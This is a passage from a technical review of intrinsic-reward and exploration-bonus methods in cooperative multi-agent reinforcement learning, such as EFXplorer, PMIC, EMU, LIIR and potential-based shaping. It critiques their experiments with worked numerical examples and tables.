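The full algorithm repeats the comparison over horizons of one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then takes a weighted average of the signals it selected. An agent can therefore learn partly from the task and partly from the bonus at the same step. In MPE and SMAX, the one-step comparison has a weight of 5%, and the weights shrink gradually as the horizon grows. The longer horizons let a team accept a short-term loss that leads to a later gain.

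### The comparison depends on the size of the bonus

Son and colleagues argue that EFXplorer removes the coefficient that mixes the two rewards. But the step rule compares a quantity measured in task reward with one measured in bonus, and nothing makes one unit of each worth the same. Multiplying every bonus by a constant also multiplies the surplus, once the budgets have adjusted. This can change which signal an agent follows:

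| What happened | Bonus × 0.1 | Original bonus | Bonus × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators cut off an escape route | Bonus | Bonus | Task |
| Predators block each other | Task | Task | Task |
| A predator drifts slightly off course | Task | Bonus | Bonus |
| The prey slips past | Task | Task | Bonus |

When the bonus is very small, the surplus is always close to zero, so the agent learns from the task after a bad step and from the bonus after a good one. This gates the bonus by task advantage. When the bonus is very large, task advantage has little effect, and the sign of the surplus determines what the agent pursues. It pursues the bonus while it is behind its target and the task once it is ahead.

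The budget cannot correct for this, because the algorithm measures it in the same units as the bonus. Son and colleagues still adjust scales by hand, multiplying the task reward in VMAS transport by 20 to make it comparable with their other benchmarks. Dividing the task advantage and the surplus by their typical sizes would make the rule less sensitive to units. The rule would still depend on a choice about how much exploration is worth, and the published experiments do not vary the bonus scale to show how much that choice matters.

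### How the budget grows

After each round of training episodes, EFXplorer decides whether the agents can aim for more exploration. It keeps only the episodes whose task return was above a running reference. From these, it picks the one in which the team collected the most bonus, and moves each agent's budget towards the bonus that agent collected:

new z_i = α_z × (bonus collected) + (1 − α_z) × old z_i

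Suppose the reference is 100 and three episodes have task returns of 95, 104 and 110, with total bonuses of 60, 30 and 24. The algorithm rejects the first episode despite its high bonus and chooses the second. If an agent's budget was 2 and it collected 3 in the chosen episode, an update rate α_z of 0.7 gives it a new budget of 2.7. If no episode beats the reference, the budgets stay the same.

Budgets can also fall, because the chosen episode may contain less bonus than the current target. In a ten-agent SMAX battle, the average budget rose from 0.98 after a million steps to 2.01 after ten million, then fell to 1.74 after twenty million. In the five-agent version, it kept rising from 0.94 to 2.58.

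The running reference never falls, because it only moves towards the task return of the chosen episode, and that return is always higher than the reference. If the team's performance collapses, there may be no qualifying episode, and the budgets then freeze. This stops the team from raising its targets during a bad period, but it doesn't lower targets that may have caused the collapse.

A reference that rises too quickly can also cause problems, because one lucky episode then has a large effect on it. On VMAS transport, the final return was 1.00 when the reference moved 20% of the way to each chosen return and 0.85 when it moved 90%. This difference is only suggestive, because each setting had three runs and the results varied widely between them. On two other VMAS tasks, the rate made little difference.

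### How much does the constraint guarantee?

Son and colleagues prove that the team's task return cannot fall below the reference if every action the new policy might take has a non-negative task advantage under the reference policy. This condition is far stricter than necessary, because good steps can make up for bad ones. It is also almost impossible to meet. In any state, the advantages average to zero over the reference policy's choices, so some are negative unless all its possible actions are equally good. A policy that gives every available action some probability will sometimes take the actions with negative advantages.

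EFXplorer therefore uses the condition as a guide and does not enforce it. An individual update can even move away from the condition, as happened on the step where the predator drifted off course.

There is a further gap because the algorithm judges a new policy using states that the old policy visited. If all the agents change at once, the team may reach quite different states. The paper bounds the resulting error in estimated task return by

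4εγNd / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of agents, ε is the largest possible task advantage in absolute value, and d is the largest change in any agent's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and d = 0.01, the error could be as much as 20 for five agents and 40 for ten. The real error may be much smaller, but the bound grows with the team, and it leaves out mistakes by the critic.

Using the previous policy as the reference creates another risk, which is that small losses can accumulate. If each update lowered the return by 1%, a drop too small to notice among noisy episodes, 100 updates would leave the team with 37% of its original return, and the floor would have fallen with it. The outer loop does keep a record of better performance, but it controls only the budgets.

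Son and colleagues adapted a stricter method from safe reinforcement learning, but it learned poorly, unlike the version that tolerates temporary losses. The stricter method carries the worst margin in an episode back to earlier steps, so a single bad moment counts against every step before it. On VMAS transport, it made no progress at any budget update rate they tried. On VMAS balance, in which four agents lift a package on a rod, it did no better than MAPPO.

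### EFXplorer against fixed weights

In the main experiments, with five runs per method, EFXplorer generally reached higher returns than MAPPO, IPPO and several exploration methods on SMAX, VMAS and MPE. On the two MABrax robots, it roughly matched or slightly beat the alternatives. Comparing it with the same bonus at a fixed weight is more useful for choosing a method.

Only the middle one of three fixed bonus weights worked well on MPE-corridor. A finer search on VMAS transport showed the same sensitivity, since a weight slightly too high ruined task performance and one too low produced no useful exploration. Changing EFXplorer's budget update rate mainly affected how fast it learned.

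The advantage is much smaller on MPE-tag and on VMAS-wheel, a task in which four agents turn a heavy rod at a target speed. Son and colleagues tried five settings of each method on these tasks, with five runs per setting. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and a chosen reference performance scores 1. The table gives the average final return over all settings and the number of training steps before the average return first reached 0.8.

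| Method | MPE-tag: return | MPE-tag: steps | VMAS-wheel: return | VMAS-wheel: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.99 | 11.70 million | 1.00 | 2.61 million |
| Lagrangian | 0.69 | Never | 0.42 | 5.50 million |
| EFXplorer | 1.00 | 11.25 million | 1.00 | 2.25 million |

Fixed weights ranging from 0.01 to 1 achieved almost the same average return as EFXplorer, so a designer could have picked nearly any weight in that range for these two tasks. The researchers had chosen these tasks because the final returns were already similar, so the result does not contradict the problems on the corridor. EFXplorer learned slightly faster, but it takes about 1.7 times as long to train as plain MAPPO and uses twice the graphics memory. Some of the extra time and memory goes to learning the successor distance, which the fixed-weight version also needs.

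The largest reported gap is on SMAX's 5m_vs_6m battle. After 20 million steps, EFXplorer had a scaled return of 0.80 and won 60% of its games, while fixed weights of 0.1 and 1 both gave returns of about 0.3. EFXplorer's marines stayed together and drew out small groups of enemies, while the marines trained with a fixed weight of 1 split up and died early.

But both weights may have been too large for SMAX. Oh and colleagues multiply the same kind of bonus by 0.01 there before applying a weight of 0.1, for an effective weight of 0.001. If Son and colleagues did not scale the bonus this way, their baselines weighted it at least 100 times as heavily. Testing weights between 0.001 and 0.1 would show how much of the gap remains.

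The budget experiments support EFXplorer's design more clearly. Fixing the budget at its low starting value suppressed exploration, because agents were nearly always ahead of their targets and followed the task. Fixing it at a high value increased exploration and disrupted coordination. Adjusting the budget made more difference on VMAS transport, where the team has more to discover, than on VMAS-wheel. On transport, the return after six million steps was 0.16 with the budget fixed at its starting value and 0.76 with the full method. After nine million steps, the returns were 0.80 and 1.07. On VMAS-wheel, the final returns were 0.96 with the fixed budget and 1.01 with the full method.

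Son and colleagues also replaced the hard choice between signals with a smooth one. Coordination collapsed at high temperatures, which blend the signals much like a fixed weight, and the calculation became numerically unstable at very low temperatures. The soft influence gate's smooth response, however, was meant to protect against small errors in the critic. EFXplorer's hard choice lacks this protection when the two signals are nearly equal.

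### Was the Lagrangian comparison fair?

For teams, the Lagrangian alternative gives each agent the advantage

A_int + λ · A_ext

where λ is the multiplier. After each batch, the algorithm lowers λ if the average task advantage was positive and raises it if the average was negative. Son and colleagues point out a basic limitation: every step in the batch shares the same λ, so the method cannot block the bonus on a harmful step while allowing it on a helpful one. A batch can look fine on average even if the agents blocked the corridor several times.

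The starting value of λ also matters a great deal. In the main comparison, λ started at 0.2 or 1, and only the higher value avoided a collapse in coordination. Because λ multiplies the task advantage, these values correspond to bonus weights of 5 and 1. The fixed weight that worked on the corridor was 0.1 (λ = 10), so even the better Lagrangian run started with a bonus weight ten times as large.

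The wider search has the same problem. On MPE-tag and VMAS-wheel, the researchers tried values from 0.01 to 1 for both the fixed bonus weight and the starting multiplier. For the multiplier, this range corresponds to bonus weights from 1 to 100. The poor Lagrangian averages in the table may be largely due to these starting points.

In principle, λ should have risen to correct them, but it may have moved too slowly. Its step size was 0.001, and an MPE run with 200 parallel episodes of 256 steps allows about 586 batches. If λ changes once per batch, an average task advantage of −0.1 throughout training would raise it by only 0.06. Raising λ from 1 to 10 would require an average advantage of about −15. A larger step size would raise λ faster but could bring back the oscillations.

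On VMAS-wheel, the Lagrangian teams' average return reached 0.8 during training but finished at 0.42. The update rule may explain the drop. While the team is improving, positive task advantages lower λ, which gives the bonus more influence just as the team has learned to do the task.

Oh and colleagues also included Lagrangian training in their comparison on seven tasks. The table shows the mean return and standard deviation, beside the mean for a fixed weight of 0.1:

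| Task | Fixed weight | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| MPE-corridor | −259 | −1238 ± 1019 |
| MPE-tag | 3542 | 2400 ± 180 |
| SMAX-3s5z | 0.585 | 0.200 ± 0.056 |
| SMAX-27m | 0.449 | 0.258 ± 0.065 |
| Ant | 2509 | 2623 ± 427 |
| Ant carrying a ball | 1540 | 1697 ± 292 |
| Half-cheetah | 2746 | 2874 ± 141 |

Lagrangian training did badly on the corridor, MPE-tag and both SMAX battles. On MPE-tag and SMAX it scored well below plain MAPPO, which had no bonus. But it was statistically tied for best of all the methods tested on the three locomotion tasks, and had the highest mean on the half-cheetah, so a multiplier is not always a poor way to control a bonus.

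One likely reason for the split is that the definition of novelty differs between tasks. For the ant and the half-cheetah, Oh and colleagues compute novelty from the speeds of the robot's joints. An agent seeking this bonus tries new ways of moving its legs, which is also how it learns to run, so too much weight on the bonus does limited harm. On the MPE tasks, novelty depends on position, and a predator can earn the bonus by leaving the chase. In SMAX, novelty depends partly on a unit's health, so a marine may earn a bonus simply by taking damage.

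## Can the bonus depend on the return of whole episodes instead of single steps?

MAGIC's gate relies on a critic's estimate of how well a single step went. The return of a finished episode needs no estimate because it is the sum of the rewards the team received. It also includes delayed effects, such as a catch three steps after a predator moves aside, even if a critic has not learned to predict them.

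The drawback is that an episode's return is a single number covering every action by every agent. Suppose blocking a teammate lowers the team's return by 5 on average, while returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 for other reasons. A rule that gives the bonus only in above-average episodes would still reward blocking about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for harmless behaviour. This difference discourages blocking over hundreds of episodes, but in any one episode the rule is little better than chance. Yu and colleagues chose to gate the bonus at each step partly for this reason. They argue that feedback on whole episodes is too coarse, and arrives too late, to show whether a particular action deserves a bonus.

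### PMIC: copying good episodes and avoiding poor ones

Some methods reward agents for coordinating closely, but a team can coordinate closely on a poor plan. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, illustrate this with a task called Wildlife Rescue, in which two agents each choose an animal to rescue and share a reward:

| | Partner: tiger | Partner: deer | Partner: cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
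| **Deer** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best plan is for both agents to rescue the tiger. But an agent whose partner picks an animal at random can expect −6.3 from the tiger, −5.7 from the deer and +3.7 from the cat, so early in training the cat looks best. A bonus for coordination can then make matters worse, because it also rewards two agents for always rescuing the cat together. In the experiments, SIC and VM3-AC, which reward coordination regardless of return, settled on inferior plans more often than PMIC did.

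PMIC measures coordination as the mutual information between the state s and the team's joint action u:

I(s; u) = H(u) − H(u | s)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The mutual information is high when the team acts differently in different states but predictably in each one. For example, if two states are equally common and the team always attacks in one and retreats in the other, H(u) is 1 bit, H(u | s) is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the team always attacks in both states, the mutual information is 0.

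PMIC then raises this quantity for behaviour from good episodes and lowers it for behaviour from poor ones:

1. After each episode, the algorithm compares the return with two numbers: the average return of recent episodes and the lowest return in a buffer of good episodes.
2. If the return beats both, the episode joins the good buffer. Once that buffer is full, the new episode replaces the worst one in it. All other episodes go into a poor buffer, where they replace the oldest.
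3. One network learns from the good buffer which joint actions go with which states. Another learns the same from the poor buffer.
4. At each step, the bonus is w₊ times the first network's score minus w₋ times the second network's score, where w₊ and w₋ are fixed weights.

The bonus therefore varies from step to step, although the labels "good" and "poor" apply to whole episodes. It is larger when agents do what the team did in similar states during good episodes. Unlike MAGIC's bonus, it can be negative.

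PMIC's sorting rule is strict. If recent episodes averaged 50 and the worst episode in the good buffer returned 60, an episode that returns 55 goes into the poor buffer. PMIC then discourages the team's behavior in that episode, even though it did better than usual. The strictness helps if performance declines, because the good buffer keeps the team's best episodes, whereas the running average behind MAGIC's gate falls with the team's returns.

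Good episodes can also contain bad stretches. For tasks in which several agents control one simulated robot, Li and colleagues cut each episode into 50-step pieces and sorted them by the reward earned in each piece. Judging shorter pieces separates good behavior from bad more precisely, but it misses any effect that comes after a piece ends, so it partly brings back the problem that whole episodes avoid.

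Two experiments on Wildlife Rescue show how strongly the sorting of episodes affects what a team learns. In one, the researchers trained the first network only on episodes in which both agents rescued the tiger, and its bonus quickly led a new team to the tiger. Training the network on joint rescues of the cat led the new team to rescue the cat instead. In the other experiment, a team had settled on an inferior plan after two million steps. Its return gradually rose once the researchers began to penalise the coordination found in poor episodes.

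PMIC outperformed the alternatives on all six MPE tasks in the paper, including predator-prey with 3, 6, 12 and 24 predators. Each method was run ten times. PMIC also improved RODE, a backbone that assigns roles to agents, on six SMAC maps. On a six-agent half-cheetah, it took about 27% longer to train than plain MADDPG.

Yu and colleagues got much weaker results from PMIC when they used it as a baseline for MAGIC. The table gives win rates over five runs:

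| Task | MAPPO | PMIC |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 94.1% | 89.3% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.5% | 83.7% |
| Corridor | 54.8% | 61.2% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| MMM2 | 81.4% | 72.1% |
| Protoss 5 vs 5 (SMACv2) | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Average | 73.3% | 69.4% |

In Yu and colleagues' results, PMIC does worse than its backbone on every task except corridor. Tuning may explain part of the conflict between the two papers' results. Li and colleagues chose both of PMIC's weights separately for each task, from values between 0.0001 and 1, and warn that performance suffers if either is too large or too small. Yu and colleagues did not tune settings for each map. The backbones also differ, and each paper's results favour its own method. A designer who can't tune two weights for every new task should probably expect results closer to Yu and colleagues'.

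### EMU: paying for states that have led to success

A team can start a battle well and still lose it. *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Na, Seo and Moon, 2024) describes two battles on 5m_vs_6m that went the same way for the first ten steps, with the marines concentrating on one enemy and all staying alive. One team then lost a marine at step 12. It still had a chance for a few more steps, but it had lost three marines by about step 20 and went on to lose the battle. PMIC would place this whole battle in the poor buffer, including its good opening.

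EMU, a method by Na and colleagues, evaluates states instead. It stores the states that the team has visited and the highest return the team has earned from each one. It also marks a state as desirable if the state occurred in an episode whose return reached a threshold. In SMAC, reaching the threshold means earning the maximum return, which requires defeating every enemy. In Google Research Football, a simulated football game, it means scoring a goal. The opening states of the lost battle are still marked as desirable because they also occurred in a battle that the team won.

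When a step leads to state s′, the team receives the bonus

γ · (N_good / N_visits) · [H(s′) − max Q(s′, a)]

N_visits is the number of times the algorithm has recalled this state's entry in memory, and N_good is how many of those recalls were followed by success. H(s′) is the highest return remembered from the state (not an entropy here), and max Q(s′, a) is the return the team's current value estimates predict.

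Suppose the best remembered return from a state is 12, the current estimate is 8, and three of ten visits led to a win. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.19. Later, nine visits in ten lead to a win and the estimate has risen to 11.5, so the bonus falls to 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A state that has never led to a win gets no bonus. The bonus therefore helps move the value estimates toward the best returns so far and shrinks as they get closer, which is why EMU doesn't need a bonus weight for each task.

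Na and colleagues prove that the bonus gives the right learning signal as the policy approaches the best one, assuming that the best policy succeeds every time it passes through a desirable state. In a game with a lot of luck, the bonus may not disappear. If the best policy wins only half the time from some state, earning 12 for a win and 0 for a loss, the correct estimate of the return is 6. The best remembered return is still 12, which is 6 higher, so the team keeps receiving a bonus of 0.99 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.97 for reaching that state. EMU could then lead the team to prefer a gamble to a safer option with the same average return.

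The memory also has to recognise similar states, because a team rarely returns to exactly the same one. EMU compresses each state into four numbers and treats two states as the same if these numbers are close enough. The compression network learns both to predict the best return and to reconstruct the original state. Reconstruction matters because very different situations can have the same return. In a test on 5m_vs_6m without the EMU bonus and with a wide margin for treating states as the same, the average win rate over two million training steps was 0.1% when the network learned only to predict returns and 64.3% when it also learned to reconstruct states.

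In five runs per map, EMU learned faster and won more often on the SMAC maps than its two backbones (QPLEX and CDS), with the largest improvements on the hardest maps. It also did better in football, where the only rewards were +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. A simpler use of the same memory, without the bonus, gave results that varied widely between runs.

The paper also compares EMU's bonus with a novelty bonus, which rewards states unlike those earlier in the episode. With the novelty bonus in place of EMU's, the agents did worse than the backbone with no bonus. Dividing the novelty bonus by ten helped, but EMU still performed best. The researchers also found that a curiosity bonus hurt performance on the hardest SMAC maps other than corridor, so they left it out on those maps. They argue that reaching a new state does not by itself improve coordination, because agents in a familiar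 situation may still need to find the right combination of actions.

But EMU can only reward a success after it has happened. Na and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be very effective until the team has found some desirable states, and they suggest adding another exploration bonus until then. Another option is to lower the return threshold. In a single-agent task with a simulated two-legged walker, a threshold of 500 worked better than 1,000 because the agent rarely reached 1,000 early in training. Na and colleagues also propose updating the threshold from the average return in memory, so that states that once counted as desirable stop earning a bonus as the agent improves.

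### LIIR: learning the bonus from its effect on the team

A designer might also let the algorithm work out for itself what to reward. Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, give each agent a neural network that produces its bonus, and train that network to increase the team's task return. The training has two levels:

1. Each agent updates its policy using the task reward plus its own learned bonus, multiplied by a weight.
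2. The algorithm estimates how this update changes the team's task return.
3. It works backwards through the update to find out how a slightly different bonus would have changed the return, and adjusts the bonus networks accordingly.

The calculation in the last step is a product of two rates of change:

change in return per unit of bonus = (change in return per change in policy) × (change in policy per unit of bonus)

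Suppose one more unit of bonus for stepping aside makes a predator 2 percentage points more likely to do it, and each percentage point raises the team's return by 0.3. The product is +0.6, so LIIR increases the bonus for stepping aside. If one more unit of bonus for blocking makes blocking 2 points more likely, and each point lowers the return by 0.2, the product is −0.4 and LIIR reduces that bonus. LIIR needs no separate gate because the bonus already depends on what helps the task. It also evaluates each agent separately, which a single episode return cannot do.

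In the second step, LIIR uses a centralised critic to estimate how the new policies affect the return, so errors in the critic can still distort the bonus. The calculation also covers only one policy update. A bonus that would increase the return only after hundreds of updates, such as one for exploring an area that contains a distant reward, gets no credit for it. And if the team has never received any task reward, every estimated change in return is zero, and the bonus networks have nothing to learn from.

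The idea comes from a single-agent method in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018), which improved learning on all 15 Atari games tested. The method also helped on four of five simulated robots when the task reward arrived 20 steps late. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer called LIIR a "straightforward extension" of this method to teams. Du and colleagues report that LIIR performed well against other methods in StarCraft II battles. LIIR still adds the bonus to the task reward with a weight that someone has to choose, as *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaces this sum with a network that combines the two rewards more flexibly, and reports better results than several earlier methods in StarCraft II.

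A learned bonus might work better if a novelty bonus first helps the team find some task reward. Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran (2026), in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must give each other hints. They combined the task reward, a learned bonus and an RND novelty bonus, with weights summing to 1. All players shared one bonus network, so the bonus was less individual than LIIR's.

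Over ten runs per method, the learned bonus alone did about as well as PPO with no bonus. Combining the learned bonus with a novelty bonus beat both PPO (p = 0.013) and the learned bonus alone (p = 0.011). But the combination's advantage over PPO with only the novelty bonus, which would show whether the learned bonus adds anything, could be chance (p = 0.061). The best weights were 0.495 for the task reward, 0.495 for novelty and 0.01 for the learned bonus, the lowest value tested. Novelty may therefore have produced most of the improvement.

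### Lowering the bonus weight as the team improves

The average return can also control how much agents explore over the whole of training. In the schedule that Oh and colleagues propose, the bonus weight starts high and falls as the team's average return rises:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · σ(κ (R_target − R_avg))

Here σ is the sigmoid function from MAGIC's gate. R_avg is a running average of the team's return, R_target is a chosen level of return, and κ sets how quickly the weight responds. When the average equals the target, the weight is halfway between β_min and β_max.

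MAGIC and PMIC give agents a larger bonus when the team does well, to encourage the behaviour that helped, whereas this schedule gives them a larger bonus when the team does badly, on the assumption that the team has not yet found a good plan. If the bonus itself is instead causing the poor performance, the schedule keeps its weight high and the team keeps doing badly.

The schedule's effect also depends on how its settings compare with the size of the returns. The table applies the formula to four of the tasks, using the published settings and the final average return of the full method:

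| Task | β_min to β_max | κ | Target | Final return | Weight at return 0 | Weight at final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX-27m | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.447 | 0.4015 | 0.4013 |
| SMAX-3s5z | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.591 | 0.1256 | 0.1253 |
| MPE-corridor | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 400 | 190 | 0.493 | 0.456 |
| MPE-tag | 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.015 | 400 | 4,930 | 0.499 | 0.150 |

On SMAX-27m, the schedule barely changes the bonus weight. With κ = 0.01, the return has to rise by about 590 for the weight to cover most of its range, but returns in this battle stay below about 0.45. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this narrow range of returns keeps the weight nearly constant. The weight stays at 0.40, well above the level at which fixed weights began to hurt performance on this task. The schedule on its own scored 0.141, compared with 0.430 for MAPPO without a bonus. To work here,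 the schedule would need a κ over a thousand times larger and a target within the range of returns that the team can reach.

The corridor result is harder to explain. Oh and colleagues describe a training run in which the weight stays high until about 15 million steps and is close to its minimum of 0.1 by the time the agents have learned to pass through the gap. According to the formula, the weight would still be 0.456 at the method's average final return of 190. It would fall to 0.12 only at a return of about 690, more than two standard deviations above that average. That run may have been unusually successful, or the schedule may use returns on a different scale from the reported results.

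The test of different targets also suggests that lowering the weight matters little on the corridor. With a target of 1,000, the formula keeps the weight at about 0.50 throughout training, yet the team scored 198, close to the 190 it scored with a target of 400. Oh and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is not sensitive to the target, but it is equally consistent with the schedule having little effect on this task.

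On MPE-tag, the weight falls early and is almost at its minimum by the time the return reaches 600, about an eighth of its final value. The schedule is therefore close to a fixed weight of 0.15 for most of training.

Oh and colleagues prove that the weight and the average return settle at stable values if

κ (β_max − β_min) · L / 4 < 1

where L is the greatest rate at which the team's eventual return changes with the weight. The proof assumes that the policy has time to adapt before the weight changes much. It shows that the schedule won't oscillate for ever, but not that it settles at a good weight. On SMAX-27m, the weight settles almost immediately at a value that ruins performance.

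### Giving each agent a weight based on reliability

The second part of the method adjusts the bonus weight for each agent. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent with a steady novelty bonus can explore productively, while an agent whose bonus fluctuates is more likely to disrupt the team. For each agent, the algorithm keeps a running mean μ and variance σ² of the bonus, and computes

reliability = μ² / (μ² + σ²)

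h = 1 + λ (reliability − 0.5), limited to between h_min and h_max

The agent then learns from r_ext + β · h · r_int. The setting λ controls how strongly reliability affects the weight.

For example, with λ = 3, h_min = 0.1 and h_max = 2, one agent on the corridor could receive an average bonus of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so its reliability is 4/5 = 0.8 and its h is 1.9. If a second agent's bonus has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its reliability is 0.2 and its h is 0.1, so the first agent's bonus counts 19 times as much as the second's.

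The algorithm starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so every agent's reliability begins at zero. On most tasks this gives a combined weight of only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rises over the first few hundred updates. A corridor run has fewer than 600 updates, so agents receive little exploration bonus early on, when the schedule is supposed to encourage exploration most.

Reliability measures how steady the bonus is, not whether exploring helps the task. An agent that receives the same bonus on a fraction p of its steps and nothing on the rest has a reliability of p. An agent that earns a bonus only for one valuable discovery every 20 steps therefore has a reliability of 0.05, while one that earns the same small bonus at every step by drifting through empty space has a reliability of 1.

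The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the return over ten runs for each version, next to the mean for a fixed weight of 0.1:

| Task | Fixed weight | Schedule only | Reliability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE-corridor | −259 | −552 ± 556 | −20 ± 554 | 190 ± 224 |
| MPE-tag | 3,542 | 3,392 ± 584 | 3,823 ± 714 | 4,930 ± 404 |
| SMAX-3s5z | 0.585 | 0.582 ± 0.019 | 0.476 ± 0.033 | 0.591 |
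| SMAX-27m | 0.449 | 0.141 ± 0.021 | 0.448 ± 0.007 | 0.447 ± 0.005 |
| Ant | 2,509 | 2,583 ± 351 | 2,577 ± 368 | 2,940 ± 312 |
| Ant carrying a ball | 1,540 | 1,690 ± 231 | 1,342 ± 159 | 1,846 ± 261 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,746 | 2,762 ± 168 | 2,589 ± 170 | 2,870 ± 113 |

The full method has the highest average, or is statistically tied for it, on all seven tasks. It clearly beats the fixed weight on MPE-tag and the three robot tasks. The difference could be chance on the corridor and both SMAX battles, though the full method's results vary much less on the corridor. Any advantage of the schedule alone over the fixed weight could be chance, and it does far worse on SMAX-27m.

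The full method also has ten settings, six of which differ between tasks. A fixed weight has only one setting, which is simpler to choose than a target return, a minimum weight, a maximum weight and a slope.

On SMAX-27m, adding the reliability measure to the schedule raises the return from 0.141 to 0.447. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the measure restraining agents whose bonuses are noisy, but the gain could also come from lowering the weight for everyone. With λ = 5, any marine whose reliability is below 0.32 has h = 0.1, and its weight falls from 0.40 to 0.04. If most of the 27 marines were below 0.32, the measure would have reduced an excessive weight to a safe level, and the differences between marines might not matter. A run that gives every marine the same weight, set to the average of β · h, would separate the two explanations.

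MPE-tag raises a similar doubt. The method improves most over a fixed weight there, but all six predators had similar reliability, so it can't have gained much by favouring some over others. A better overall weight doesn't easily explain the improvement either, because the return was 3,622 with no bonus, 3,542 with a fixed weight of 0.1 and 3,392 with the schedule alone, differences well within the variation between runs. The timing may matter, because the two parts together make the weight start low, rise and then fall.

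The evidence for treating agents differently is better on the corridor. Early in training, agents in open space had steady bonuses while those near the gap had erratic ones, and some agents' reliability scores differed by more than 0.3. Every value of λ above zero improved on the schedule alone. The average return was −143 at λ = 0.5, 27 at λ = 1, −83 at λ = 2 and 190 at λ = 3.

Oh and colleagues also tested other bonuses with the reliability measure on the corridor, in five runs each. The average return was −1,097 with visit counts, −1,297 with a bonus for unpredictable action choices and −1,626 with RND. The researchers blame the poor results on all the agents having similar reliability under these bonuses. However, these runs used λ = 1.5 instead of 3, and the bonuses may suit the corridor less well than successor distance. Running each bonus at a fixed weight without the reliability measure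 would show how much of the failure comes from the bonus itself.

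## Can the bonus guide learning without changing which policy is best?

A gate or a falling weight limits how much bonus agents collect, but the bonus still counts towards the return they learn to maximise, so in the package example roaming becomes the best plan once the weight is high enough. A designer can prevent this by making the bonus cancel out over each episode, by keeping it too small to change the ranking of policies, or by using it only to collect experience for a policy that learns from task reward alone.

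### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount how a bicycle-riding robot learned to ride in small circles. Its designers had rewarded it for moving towards a goal, and it lost nothing by moving away again. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to close this loophole. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

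F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. An agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it again by moving back. Suppose γ = 0.9, the package's starting point has a potential of 0, and a point halfway to the goal has a potential of 10. Pushing the package halfway earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Pushing it back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later. The round trip earns nothing.

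The same cancellation happens on any route. Over an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The agent cannot influence the first, because the episode starts in s₀ before the agent acts. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy does not change.

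This also holds from any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the highest task return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. With shaping, it becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the ranking of actions does not change.

When episodes stop after a fixed time, the bonus can still change which policy is best. With γ = 0.95 and 25 steps, a team that finishes in a state with a potential of 10 would keep 0.95²⁵ × 10 ≈ 2.8 in discounted bonus, so it might head for that state just before time runs out. Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

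A good potential can make learning much easier. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using V*(s), the best return attainable from each state. The shaped reward is then r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), the one-step advantage under the best policy. On average it is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew V* would have little need for exploration. A critic's estimate of V* doesn't help early in a sparse-reward task, because the estimate is zero everywhere, which makes the shaping reward zero too.

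### What the guarantee means for a team

Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents and to potentials that change during training. Forbes and colleagues explain that this form of shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

The same cancellation explains this. If an agent's teammates keep their policies fixed, shaping changes that agent's return by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so it would gain no more or less by switching policies than it would without shaping. This holds even if each agent has its own potential.

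However, the guarantee preserves poor equilibria as well as good ones. In the Wildlife Rescue task, two agents earn 11 for rescuing the tiger together and 7 for rescuing the deer together. Both plans are equilibria, because an agent that changes its choice alone lowers the reward. Potential-based shaping keeps both, but it can affect which one the agents learn. A potential that favours the deer could lead them to settle on the worse plan.

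A designer also has to choose the potential. LIGS (Mguni and colleagues, 2022) trains an extra learner, the Generator, to do this. The Generator observes the team during training and chooses which states get a bonus and how large it is. It is penalized for switching the bonus on, so it learns to do this only where the bonus is useful enough. MAGIC's gate instead applies a fixed rule to the advantage of each step.

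Switching a shaping reward on and off could break the cancellation. If the bonus were on while the team pushed the package halfway and off while the team pushed it back, the team would keep the 9. The potential therefore has to count as zero whenever the bonus is off, so that switching it off cancels the gain. LIGS uses a potential-based bonus, and Mguni and colleagues prove that it leaves the best team policies unchanged. They report better results than earlier methods on foraging tasks and StarCraft II battles.

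### Paying back a novelty bonus

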